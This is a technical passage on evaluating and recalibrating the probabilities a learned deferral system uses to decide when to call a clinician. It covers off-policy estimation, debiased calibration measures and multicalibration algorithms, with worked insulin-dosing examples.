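With the cell error $e(s,t)$ and the group errors defined earlier, four numbers describe the result:

$$\text{overall} = \Big|\sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,e(s,t)\Big| \qquad \text{time} = \sum_t \big|E_{\text{time}}(t)\big|$$

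$$\text{state} = \sum_s \big|E_{\text{state}}(s)\big| \qquad \text{cell} = \sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,\big|e(s,t)\big|$$

For the two four-cell examples, they are:

| | Overall | Time | State | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Table 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The cell error is always at least as large as the time and state errors, because errors in different cells can cancel when grouped by time or by state. If it is much larger than both, the four-part split of the squared error shows how much of it comes from the interaction between time and state.

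The report should also give the weights. Visit shares should come from the system's own runs, since these shares depend on who is acting. If weighting cells equally gives very different results from weighting them by visit share, the rare cells are probably the inaccurate ones.

Plots should show learned and true probabilities on one scale, which the 2021 plots did not. A grid of cells coloured by error is also useful because it shows even the errors that cancel in both averages. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) shows the benefit of separate curves, though for a different kind of prediction. In one of its examples, the average calibration curve stays close to the ideal line, while the curves for groups with similar stated uncertainty are much further from it.

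### What logged data leave out

To find the gain from deferring in a cell, an analyst must compare the average outcome when the expert acts now with the average outcome when the machine acts now. In both cases, the system follows its deferral rule afterwards. If the only data are records of the expert's own decisions, the analyst can't observe either average directly, because the expert also made all the later decisions.

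Less data is missing in one-step deferral. The analyst can run the machine on any past scan with a known diagnosis, so only the expert's answers may be missing.

Each patient's record shows the outcome under either the machine or the expert, never both. If the machine would harm 30% of patients and the expert 10%, deferring could be better for between 20% and 30% of patients, depending on how many both would harm. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Logged data can therefore be used to test whether deferring has the higher expected value, but usually not to measure how often it gives the better outcome.

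### Reweighting and doubly robust estimates

*Reweighting*, or importance sampling, estimates the machine's harm rate from the visits where the expert did what the machine would have done. Suppose the machine would always take an action that the expert takes on 5% of visits. In 1,000 visits to a cell, the expert takes that action about 50 times, and each of those visits counts 1/0.05 = 20 times. If 25 of the 50 patients came to harm, the machine's estimated harm rate is 25 × 20/1,000 = 50%.

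Over several steps, the weight of an episode is a product of ratios:

$$\rho = \prod_{k=t}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy under evaluation. If it requires three such actions in a row, the few episodes that match each have a weight of 8,000. In a dataset of 1,000 episodes, the estimated harm rate is zero if no episode matches and 800% if one matches and the patient came to harm. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but the estimate then depends on that one patient.

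A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the reweighted records to correct it. For a single step,

$$\hat V = \hat Q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a_{\text{machine}}} \frac{Y_i - \hat Q}{\hat e}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the harm rate that the model predicts after the machine's action, $\hat e$ is the estimated probability that the expert takes this action, and $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ came to harm. In the example, where the true values are 50% and 5%, the results are:

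| | $\hat e$ = 5% | $\hat e$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model predicts 25% | 50% | 37.5% |

The estimate is correct if either the model or the expert's action probability is correct. With an accurate model, its standard error is 7 points, compared with 10 for reweighting alone. The sequential version corrects the estimate at every step, so the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of whole rewards.

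Neither method works if the expert never takes the machine's action. Reweighting then has no records to use, and the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction. Both methods also fail if the expert used facts missing from the record. In the earlier lunch example, both would reproduce the misleading harm rate in the records.

Very unequal weights are a warning sign, and a common check is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum \rho_i)^2/\sum \rho_i^2$. If 49 episodes have a weight of 1 and a 50th has a weight of 100, the effective size is 2.2. An analyst can leave out cells with a small effective size, but should then report what share of decisions they contain. A clinic could avoid most of these problems by flipping a coin to choose who acts in a few decisions where either choice is acceptable, because the probability of each choice is then known and no hidden fact can influence the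 choice.

### Finer measures look worse by chance

A single outcome is either yes or no, so even a perfect probability differs from the observed frequency. For a true and stated probability $p$ and $n$ independent cases, the expected absolute gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated system an expected absolute calibration error of about 0.08 with 25 cases and 0.013 with 1,000. Dividing 1,000 cases into 40 cells of 25 therefore makes its average measured error about six times larger.

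Suppose there are 12,000 independent decisions, spread evenly over eight states and 15 time steps, and the system correctly states 0.5 every time. The measured errors would be:

| Groups | Cases per group | Expected measured error |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions together | 12,000 | 0.004 |
| 8 states | 1,500 | 0.010 |
| 15 time steps | 800 | 0.014 |
| 120 cells | 100 | 0.040 |

Someone who compared these numbers directly might conclude that the system was calibrated overall but not by cell.

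Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect in the ECE. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the measured error was systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width.

Coarse groups can instead hide calibration error, because overestimates and underestimates cancel within each group. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) measured an image classifier's calibration error as about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins. They also proved that for any choice of bins, a system with continuous scores can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

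### Subtracting the noise

Squared errors are easier to correct than absolute ones, because chance adds a known amount to their average. Let $d_i$ be the outcome minus the stated probability in case $i$. For a group $G$ with $n_G$ cases, an average difference $\bar d_G$ and a sample variance $s_G^2$, the *debiased* estimate of the squared error is

$$\bar d_G^{\,2} - \frac{s_G^2}{n_G}$$

Suppose a system states 0.5 in 25 cases and deferring is better in 16 of them. The gap is 0.14 and its square is 0.0196. Subtracting the correction of 0.0096 leaves 0.0100, or an error of about 0.10. If deferring is better in 13 cases, the corrected square is −0.0100. An analyst who averages over many groups should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back some of the bias.

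When every case in a group has the same score, this formula is the debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues study. They prove that the amount of data needed to measure the error to within half its size grows in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, rather than the number itself. For 1,248 cells, the square root is about 35. But the theorem assumes that no group is much smaller than average. With eight states, each would need at least 6.25% of the visits, so the theorem would not cover a state with 2%.

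*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected calibration error reject well-calibrated models too often. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a similar correction to obtain a confidence interval for the squared ECE.

### A simulated zero-error baseline

For absolute errors, an analyst can simulate the errors a perfectly calibrated system would have. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes this method, called *consistency resampling*. The analyst resamples the system's predictions, generates each outcome from its predicted probability and computes the calibration measure. Repeating this many times shows how large the measure gets by chance. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses such resamples to draw a band around a calibration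 curve.

In the example with 120 cells, the baseline averages 0.040, and only about 5% of perfect systems exceed 0.044, so a measured cell error of 0.055 would be evidence of real errors. Because chance and real errors partly cancel, the real error would have to be about 0.045 in every cell to produce that measurement. Subtracting the baseline would give only 0.015, a large underestimate that the debiased squared error avoids.

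### Resampling whole episodes

Consistency resampling treats each outcome as independent, but outcomes within an episode are correlated. For example, a patient who responds unusually to insulin may need the clinician at many steps. If an episode has 15 steps and the outcomes at any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 times what it would be if they were independent. A thousand such episodes contain 15,000 decisions but are only as informative as about 2,900 independent ones.

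The remedy is to resample whole episodes. The analyst draws 1,000 episodes with replacement, keeps every step of each, and recomputes the errors by time, by state and by cell. The spread of each error over many repetitions shows its uncertainty. To get a zero-error baseline that preserves the dependence, the analyst subtracts each group's average error from the errors of its cases before resampling the episodes.

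Ignoring this dependence distorts errors by state more than errors by time. Each episode contributes only one decision to a time step, so the decisions in that group are independent if the episodes are. A state may contain ten decisions about the same patient, and an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident about the error in that state.

### How many cases are enough

With 100 independent cases, the standard error of an observed frequency is at most $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$, so the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. A test at the 5% level needs about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point error.

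Collecting 100 cases of a state that accounts for 2% of visits takes about 5,000 decisions. Collecting 100 at each of 15 time steps takes 75,000 decisions, or 5,000 episodes, if the state is equally common at every step, and more if it isn't. If the expert takes the machine's action on only 5% of visits, recording 100 visits where the expert does so in each of these 15 cells takes 1.5 million decisions.

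Collecting 100 cases per cell in the insulin simulator would require at least 124,800 decisions, or 1,300 simulated days. Few clinics could collect this much data, so checking calibration on real patients will often require combining neighbouring time steps.

Testing many cells also produces false alarms. Of 120 well-calibrated cells, six on average will fail a test at the 5% level. An analyst can retest the cells that fail on new episodes.

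Learning accurate probabilities for many groups at once also takes more data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of cases needed to reach an ECE of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the whole population. If every group must reach that ECE and the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, it grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. For a fixed list of groups, such as eight states, the growth is still roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

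### Finding the worst group

An average over states can be small even if one rare state has a large error. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure based on the worst group. They sort the cases in each group $k$ by stated probability and find the range of probabilities over which the outcomes differ most in total from the predictions. Dividing this total by the size of the group gives $D_k$, known as the Kuiper statistic. They then compare it with the noise expected under perfect calibration:

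$$\max_k \frac{D_k}{\sigma_k} \qquad\qquad \sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in k} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

In one test, a model predicted whether households in Orange County, California, had a tablet computer. Recalibration reduced the overall error from 2.5 to 0.96 times the average expected by chance, so the model appeared calibrated. But the worst subgroup was still 4.5 standard deviations from perfect calibration, down from 7.2.

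The figure of 4.5 is less extreme than it seems, because it is the largest value among up to 1,000 subgroups. If the subgroups were independent and the noise close to normal, a perfect model would typically have a maximum of about 3.7 and would reach 4.5 in roughly 3% of datasets.

Dividing by the noise is essential. On data for all of California, recalibration reduced the overall error from 0.057 to 0.004, but the largest undivided error, which came from tiny subgroups and was mostly noise, rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

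Dividing by the standard deviation also makes large errors in small groups less prominent. At a stated probability of 0.5, an error of 0.3 in a group of 25 and an error of 0.03 in a group of 2,500 are both three standard deviations, but the first is much more serious for the patients in the group. A report on deferral should therefore also give each state's error in percentage points, with an interval.

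### Continuous states

Exact glucose readings rarely repeat, so an analyst has to decide which cases are similar enough to group. Nalisnick and colleagues call this the reference class problem.

*Preset groups*, such as low, normal and high glucose, are easy to explain. Choosing them before seeing the results also prevents the analyst from tailoring them to hide an error. But they miss errors that cancel within a group, for example between the lower and upper halves of the normal range.

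*Neighbourhood averages* avoid fixed boundaries by averaging the errors of the cases most similar to a given patient, for example the nearest 100. The 2025 review describes a related measure, the proximity-informed ECE, which separates cases in crowded regions from those in sparse ones because the errors of the two groups can cancel when cases with the same score are pooled. Neighbourhood averages work well for glucose alone, but similar cases become scarce as the number of measurements grows. If ten measurements are independent and evenly spread, a cube that contains 1% of patients must cover 63% of the range of each. With 100 measurements, as in the HIV data of Joshi and colleagues, it must cover 95%, so the patients inside it are not very similar.

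*Learned groups* come from a model trained to predict the system's errors from the state and the time. The analyst trains this model on half of the episodes and measures the errors in its groups on the other half, because a flexible model will find patterns in the noise of its training data. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a similar idea for calibration by score. It trains a model to correct the scores and estimates the calibration error from how much the predictions improve. If the model could also use the state, the same method would detect errors by state, including all the grouping loss in the first four-cell example.

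A learned group can reveal an unsuspected error, but failing to find one is weak evidence of calibration. A decision tree that looks for the most useful single split would find none in the second four-cell example, because neither the state nor the time reveals the error on its own. Guy and colleagues choose their splits at random, so they can reach combinations that such a tree would miss.

### What the impossibility results rule out

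Some calibration errors cannot be measured without assumptions, however much data there is. Suppose a system always gives a 0.5 probability that deferring is better, and no state occurs twice. In one case, deferring has a 0.5 chance of being better in every state. In another, it is always better in half the states and never better in the rest, and the two kinds are so finely mixed that no pattern is visible. The records look the same in both cases, although the system is perfectly calibrated in the first and wrong by 0.5 in every state in the second.

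The same problem affects calibration by score when the scores are continuous. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that if a system can output every score near 0.5, then for any method of estimating the squared ECE there are data on which the method's average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, regardless of the number of cases. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that a method can guarantee a low ECE for all possible data only if the number of distinct values its predictions take is usually at most about the square of the number of cases.

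Despite these results, an analyst can still measure errors in a fixed set of groups if each group has enough cases. SLTD's probabilities take at most 201 values, and its synthetic test has only 120 cells. With a simulator, an analyst can also measure errors at continuous states, by restarting from exactly the same state a thousand times.

An analyst can also estimate the squared ECE by assuming a limit on how much the average error varies with the score. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score, multiply the errors of each pair of neighbours and average the products. If the system is calibrated, the products average zero because the two outcomes are independent. If it overstates the probability by 0.1 near a given score, the products there average about 0.01. On average, the method never overestimates the squared ECE, and with 1,000 cases it underestimates it by at most 0.002 if the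 average error rises and falls by a total of 1 across the range of scores. However, two neighbours from the same episode may have related outcomes, so an analyst would need to pair cases from different episodes.

### Measures for threshold decisions

A deferral system compares its probability with a threshold, so a useful measure should also limit the harm from bad decisions. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure *testable* if one can estimate it reliably from limited data, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees good decisions. The ECE is actionable but not testable for continuous scores, whereas the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor is testable but not actionable.

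Suppose deferring is better in 75% of cases, and a system states a probability of 0.74 in all of those and 0.76 in the rest. Stating 0.75 every time would be perfectly calibrated, so the system's distance from calibration is only 0.01. But if it defers only when the stated probability is above 0.75, it makes the wrong decision in every case.

The researchers propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which is the largest total error over any interval of scores:

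$$\sup_{I}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p \in I\}\big]\Big|$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if deferring was better and $p$ is the stated probability. When the losses from a needless call and a missed call are scaled to add up to 1, a measure of at most 0.02 means that, at any threshold, the system loses at most 0.04 more per decision than it would with the best order-preserving correction of its scores.

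The measure can be tested, but the proven bound on the estimate's error is loose. With 10,000 cases, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing that it is within 0.05 would take about 200,000 cases.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only corrections that keep the order of the scores. Some alternatives cover all corrections if the user makes decisions slightly differently, but they are harder to estimate. With a thousand times as many cases, the estimation error falls about tenfold for these alternatives and about 32-fold for the cutoff error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) finds more generally that such tests need more data as the allowed corrections become more complex.

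All these measures group cases by score, so each is zero for the first four-cell example. The cutoff error is 0.25 for both A and B when computed separately in each state. In the second example, this per-state error is still zero because the system outputs 0.5 at both time steps and the errors cancel within the state.

### Predicting the loss in each case

Some one-step systems estimate the machine's expected loss and call the expert when that loss exceeds the penalty for a call. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating this loss for each kind of case is an ordinary regression problem, with the machine's observed losses as the data.

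For classification, the researchers also calculated the expected loss from another network's probabilities for each answer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a weak classifier whose average loss was 1.30, the best version of this method had an average absolute error of 0.28, while networks trained to predict the loss directly had errors between 1.09 and 2.77. Platt scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with one curve, raised the best version's error to 1.71. The researchers think this happened because the adjustment suits groups rather than individual cases.

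*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof by Gollakota and colleagues that predicting losses is equivalent to finding groups with calibration errors, if trivial predictions don't count.

Better estimates of the loss generally led to better deferral. With a linear model on a dataset of building energy use, replacing the worst estimator with the best reduced the average error from 7.87 to 2.41. The total loss per case, counting each call as a loss of 1, fell from 1.46 to 0.85.

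The more accurate estimator did not always give a lower total loss. For a stronger CIFAR-10 classifier, one estimator had an error of 0.48 and another had an error of 1.48. The first gave a lower total loss when a call cost 2 (0.57 compared with 0.88), but a higher one when a call cost 0.2 (0.22 compared with 0.17).

Part of the explanation may be that Vasilyev and colleagues measured absolute errors against the loss in each individual case, since nobody can observe the expected loss. Absolute error measured this way can favour the wrong estimate. If deferring is better in 30% of cases, a constant estimate of 0 has an average absolute error of 0.30, while the correct estimate of 0.3 has an error of 0.42. Squared error favours the correct estimate, at 0.21 compared with 0.30.

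### The cost of wrong handovers

The exceptions also have a simpler possible cause, which is that an average error includes many cases far from the threshold, where it does not affect the decision. A complementary measure counts only the errors that lead to a wrong handover. Let $g(s,t)$ be the average gain from deferring in a cell, after the cost of the call. The loss from wrong handovers is

$$L = \sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,\big|g(s,t)\big|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong decision in } (s,t)\}$$

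The paired runs provide every value needed, in units of reward. If needless and missed calls have fixed losses that add up to 1, $|g|$ is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. In the first four-cell example, $L$ is the avoidable loss found earlier, 0.10 per decision. Needless calls in state A account for 0.0375 of this, and missed calls in state B account for 0.0625. No term is negative, so the losses cannot cancel across states or time steps.

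Chance can inflate this measure too. If deferring and carrying on are equally good in a cell, and the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.1, random variation adds 0.04 to the cell's measured loss on average. To avoid this, an analyst can use half of the paired runs to pick the better choice and the other half to measure the gain.

In a sequential system, $L$ measures the effect of changing one decision at a time while the rule for later decisions stays fixed. Correcting many cells at once would change which states patients reach and what the system does there, so measuring the full benefit requires running the corrected system.

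The loss from wrong handovers also applies only to the current threshold. Suppose deferring is better in 90% of cases in some state, but the system gives a probability of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.55, it calls correctly and loses nothing. If the clinic becomes busier and raises the threshold to 0.7, the system stops calling in that state and loses 0.2 per decision. Measuring the calibration error of 0.3 would have revealed this risk before the change.

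## Correcting the probabilities state by state

Most recalibration methods pass every score through a single curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither can fix the first four-cell example, where the system gives a probability of 0.5 early on in both A and B. Any single curve maps both scores to the same number, but the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

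The correction can separate the two states only if it depends on the state as well as the score. If the groups do not overlap, an analyst can recalibrate each one separately. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* points out that this fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. A patient belongs to a glucose range, a time step and perhaps an age group at once, and the corrections for these groups may conflict.

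### Adjusting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm for multiaccuracy, which requires a correct average in every group on a list:

1. List the groups, such as every state and every time step, and choose a tolerance $\alpha$.
2. Find a group whose average stated probability differs from its true average by more than $\alpha$.
3. Subtract the difference from every probability in that group, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
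4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such group is left.

In the first example, the average is 0.25 too high in A and 0.25 too low in B, so the algorithm subtracts 0.25 in A and adds 0.25 in B:

| Cell | True probability | Before | After | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| A, late | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| B, early | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| B, late | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

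The averages by time are still 0.5 and 0.6. With the threshold of 0.55, all four decisions are now right, and the average loss per decision falls from 0.2225 to 0.1225. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.05 because each cell now has its own score, which is off by 0.05, so someone who judged the correction by the ECE alone would reject it.

For new cases, the system has to repeat the adjustments. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing them as a list and applying them in order.

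One pass was enough here because the two states are equally common at both time steps. In the clinic where 80% of early cases are in B, correcting the two states makes the late average, which was exactly right before, 1.6 points too high. That exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, so the algorithm would then adjust the time steps, check the states again and continue.

The adjustments must eventually stop. If a group has a share $w_G$ of the cases and its average is off by $\delta$, adjusting it reduces the mean squared error by at least $w_G\,\delta^2$. In the table, each of the two adjustments reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.03125, so it falls from 0.065 to 0.0025. If every group has a share of at least $\gamma$, each adjustment reduces the error by more than $\gamma\alpha^2$. The mean squared error starts at 1 or less, so there are at most $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ adjustments.

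In practice, the true averages are estimates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is

$$n \approx \frac{\log(K/\xi)}{\alpha^2\,\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\xi$ is the accepted chance of failure. Only the logarithm of the number of groups matters, but longer lists usually contain smaller groups. With $\xi$ = 5%, going from eight equally common states to 120 equally common cells multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and $1/\gamma$ by 15.

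### Adjusting by group and score

The multicalibration algorithm makes the same kind of adjustment to smaller sets of cases. It divides the scores into narrow intervals and searches for a group and an interval in which the average is wrong. In the first example, the cases in A with a score of 0.5 are exactly the early ones, so their score changes to 0.2. With a small enough tolerance, grouping by state and score corrects all four cells, because the score happens to identify the time step.

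In the second four-cell example, neither algorithm corrects anything if the groups are states and time steps, because the errors cancel within each group and every cell has the same score. Adding the four cells as groups solves the problem, since each score then moves by 0.3 to its true value. For the insulin simulator, that would mean 1,248 groups instead of the 109 states and time steps.

Multicalibration needs more data because the sets it checks depend on the current scores, which change with every adjustment. Repeatedly checking the same sample could fit the scores to its noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by having the algorithm submit its current average and receive a correction, with random noise added, only if that average is clearly wrong.

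According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of cases the original multicalibration algorithm needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$ for a target error $\varepsilon$. Halving the error therefore takes 128 times as many cases, compared with eight times at the best possible rate for large collections of groups. The first algorithms to reach that rate draw a new random probability for each query, so two identical readings from the same patient could trigger a call one time and not the other. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the same rate with fixed probabilities.

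These rates guarantee less for rare states because they weight a group's error by its share of all cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a state with 2% of visits can have any error at all. Keeping the error in that state to at most 0.05 requires $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

A compromise is to require correct averages in every group but calibration by score only for the population as a whole. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that this takes less data than multicalibration unless the number of groups is extremely large. In the corrected table, this compromise would be enough to remove the last 0.05 from every cell, because each cell now has a different score.

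### Letting a model find the groups

An analyst can train a second model to predict the system's errors instead of listing the groups. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) uses such a model as an auditor, adjusts the predictions wherever it finds errors, and repeats with new data. The method was tested on a system that classifies faces as male or female. Although the auditor had no information about anyone's sex or race, the system's error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, while its error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

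The method's "do-no-harm" guarantee is weak. It limits the error rate in any audited group to three times the original rate plus an allowance, so the error rate in a state could rise from 10% to more than 30%.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to find the groups. Each round trains a set of trees on the description of the case and the previous round's prediction. The rounds stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't lower it, the original predictions stay unchanged.

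Multicalibration requires adjustments that use the previous prediction as well as the description. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove that adjustments based only on the description lead to multiaccuracy, and that also allowing adjustments to be confined to a range of scores leads to multicalibration. Their method rounds the scores only once, at the end, but it still needs data because the models that make the adjustments have to be more complex.

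### Rare states

With few records, a correction can do more harm than the error it is meant to remove. *Partial pooling* applies only part of the measured correction, and a smaller part in states with fewer records. If a state has $n$ records, the analyst multiplies its measured error by

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

where $k$ is the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of the true errors between states. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the true errors vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so $k$ = 25. The typical error left in a state, as a root mean square, is then:

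| Records | Part applied | No correction | Full correction | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With four records, the full correction makes the typical error two and a half times as large, while partial pooling reduces it slightly.

Partial pooling leaves bias in unusual states. If a rare state has four records and a true error of 0.3, partial pooling removes only 0.04 of that error on average. A dangerous state that patients seldom reach therefore keeps most of its error. MCGrad is stricter and makes no separate adjustment for a group with fewer than 160 cases. It requires more cases where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, for example about 222 at a probability of 0.1.

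Another way to share data across states is to assume an order among their probabilities. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies people who make every decision themselves with advice from a model. Learning the best decision for every combination of human and model confidence gets harder as the number of combinations grows. If the event always becomes more likely as either confidence rises, the learner has to find only one threshold on the model's confidence for each level of human confidence. In data from two experiments with people, this assumption improved learning even though it was not exactly true.

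Similarly, assuming that the benefit of calling a clinician always rises with glucose would let the insulin system use 96 thresholds, one per time step, instead of 1,248 separate decisions. But it would cause errors in the lowest glucose ranges, because very low glucose is also dangerous.

### When the adjustment helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They measured the calibration error in the worst group, using a smoothed version of the ECE. These are some of the results, with the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in the third column:

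| Model and data | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

For small neural networks on tabular data, the researchers found no significant improvement overall. A newer algorithm reached 0.076 on the medical survey, but the difference from 0.086 was within the noise. On mortgage applications, however, several kinds of model improved by 0.03 to 0.07. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision model on tissue images.

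Isotonic regression often did nearly as well, and it did better on the online comments. A single curve can work this well when most groups have similar errors, but the first four-cell example was deliberately built so that they don't.

Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy, because the data held back for the adjustments is not available for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, holding back 40% gave the lowest worst-group error, but accuracy was best, by about 2 points, when only 10% was held back. On the medical survey, the original algorithm gave identical results for all six kinds of model, presumably because it had replaced their predictions almost entirely. Their accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 83.1% for always predicting the more common outcome, based on figures from Tax and colleagues.

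*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that adjustments usually reduced the error further, except on one dataset where it was already low.

Tax and colleagues report larger gains. On 11 tabular datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst-group error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. The reduction was 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people but 3% on the medical survey of 11,079. They used the noise-adjusted measure of Guy and colleagues, so a large reduction on millions of cases may be small in percentage points.

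At Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it lowered the expected calibration error for 86% of them but raised it by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth. The researchers examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations. A deferral system can itself create a difference between those populations, because its decisions change which states patients reach.

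### Working backwards from the last step

The proof that the adjustments end assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed. In a sequential system they change, because they depend on later deferrals.

In the earlier example of a risky state, calling the expert now is better only if the system would not call later from that state. Suppose the system never calls. An analyst who measures both decisions finds that calling would be better in each, and raises both probabilities above the threshold. But because the system would now call from the risky state, the earlier call is worse than waiting. It loses 1 point, while waiting would lose only 0.64.

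Correcting the last step first avoids this. The analyst uses paired runs to correct the probabilities at that step, then holds the resulting decisions fixed. The analyst then makes new paired runs for the step before, under the corrected later rule, and repeats this process back to the first step. In the example, the analyst would first add the call from the risky state and then find that waiting is better now.

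This order makes it harder to use one adjustment per state, like the 0.25 in the first four-cell example. That adjustment averages errors over all time steps, but the true probabilities at early steps can change until the later steps are corrected. The analyst can instead adjust by state within each time step, or within a short block of steps if records are scarce.

One backward pass may not be enough, because a state only summarizes the patient. Suppose deferring helps in an afternoon glucose range mainly because some patients there have skipped lunch. If the corrected system calls the clinician earlier, and the clinician asks about lunch and changes the dose, fewer patients who skipped lunch will reach that range. Deferring there will then help less often than the analyst measured.

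The analyst therefore has to run the whole corrected system, measure the errors again and repeat the pass if they are too large. There is no general guarantee that repeated passes will converge. The analyst also has to reset any threshold tuned to the old probabilities.

### Actions with no records

Every adjustment compares a stated probability with something observed, so none can help in a state where the expert never took the machine's action. Suppose the expert's treatment harms 20% of patients in that state. The machine's treatment might harm 10%, making deferral worse, or 50%, making it better. The expert's records would be the same either way, so any recalibration based on them would give the same probability, which would be wrong in at least one case.

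More groups or a finer adjustment would not help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about lending, where a community that has received few loans may provide too few examples for multicalibration to protect its members meaningfully. Partial pooling would use the average correction from other states, but that assumes the machine's treatment is about as safe in this state as in the others. Testing that assumption requires trying the treatment in this state, either in a trial or in a simulator that accurately reproduces its effects.
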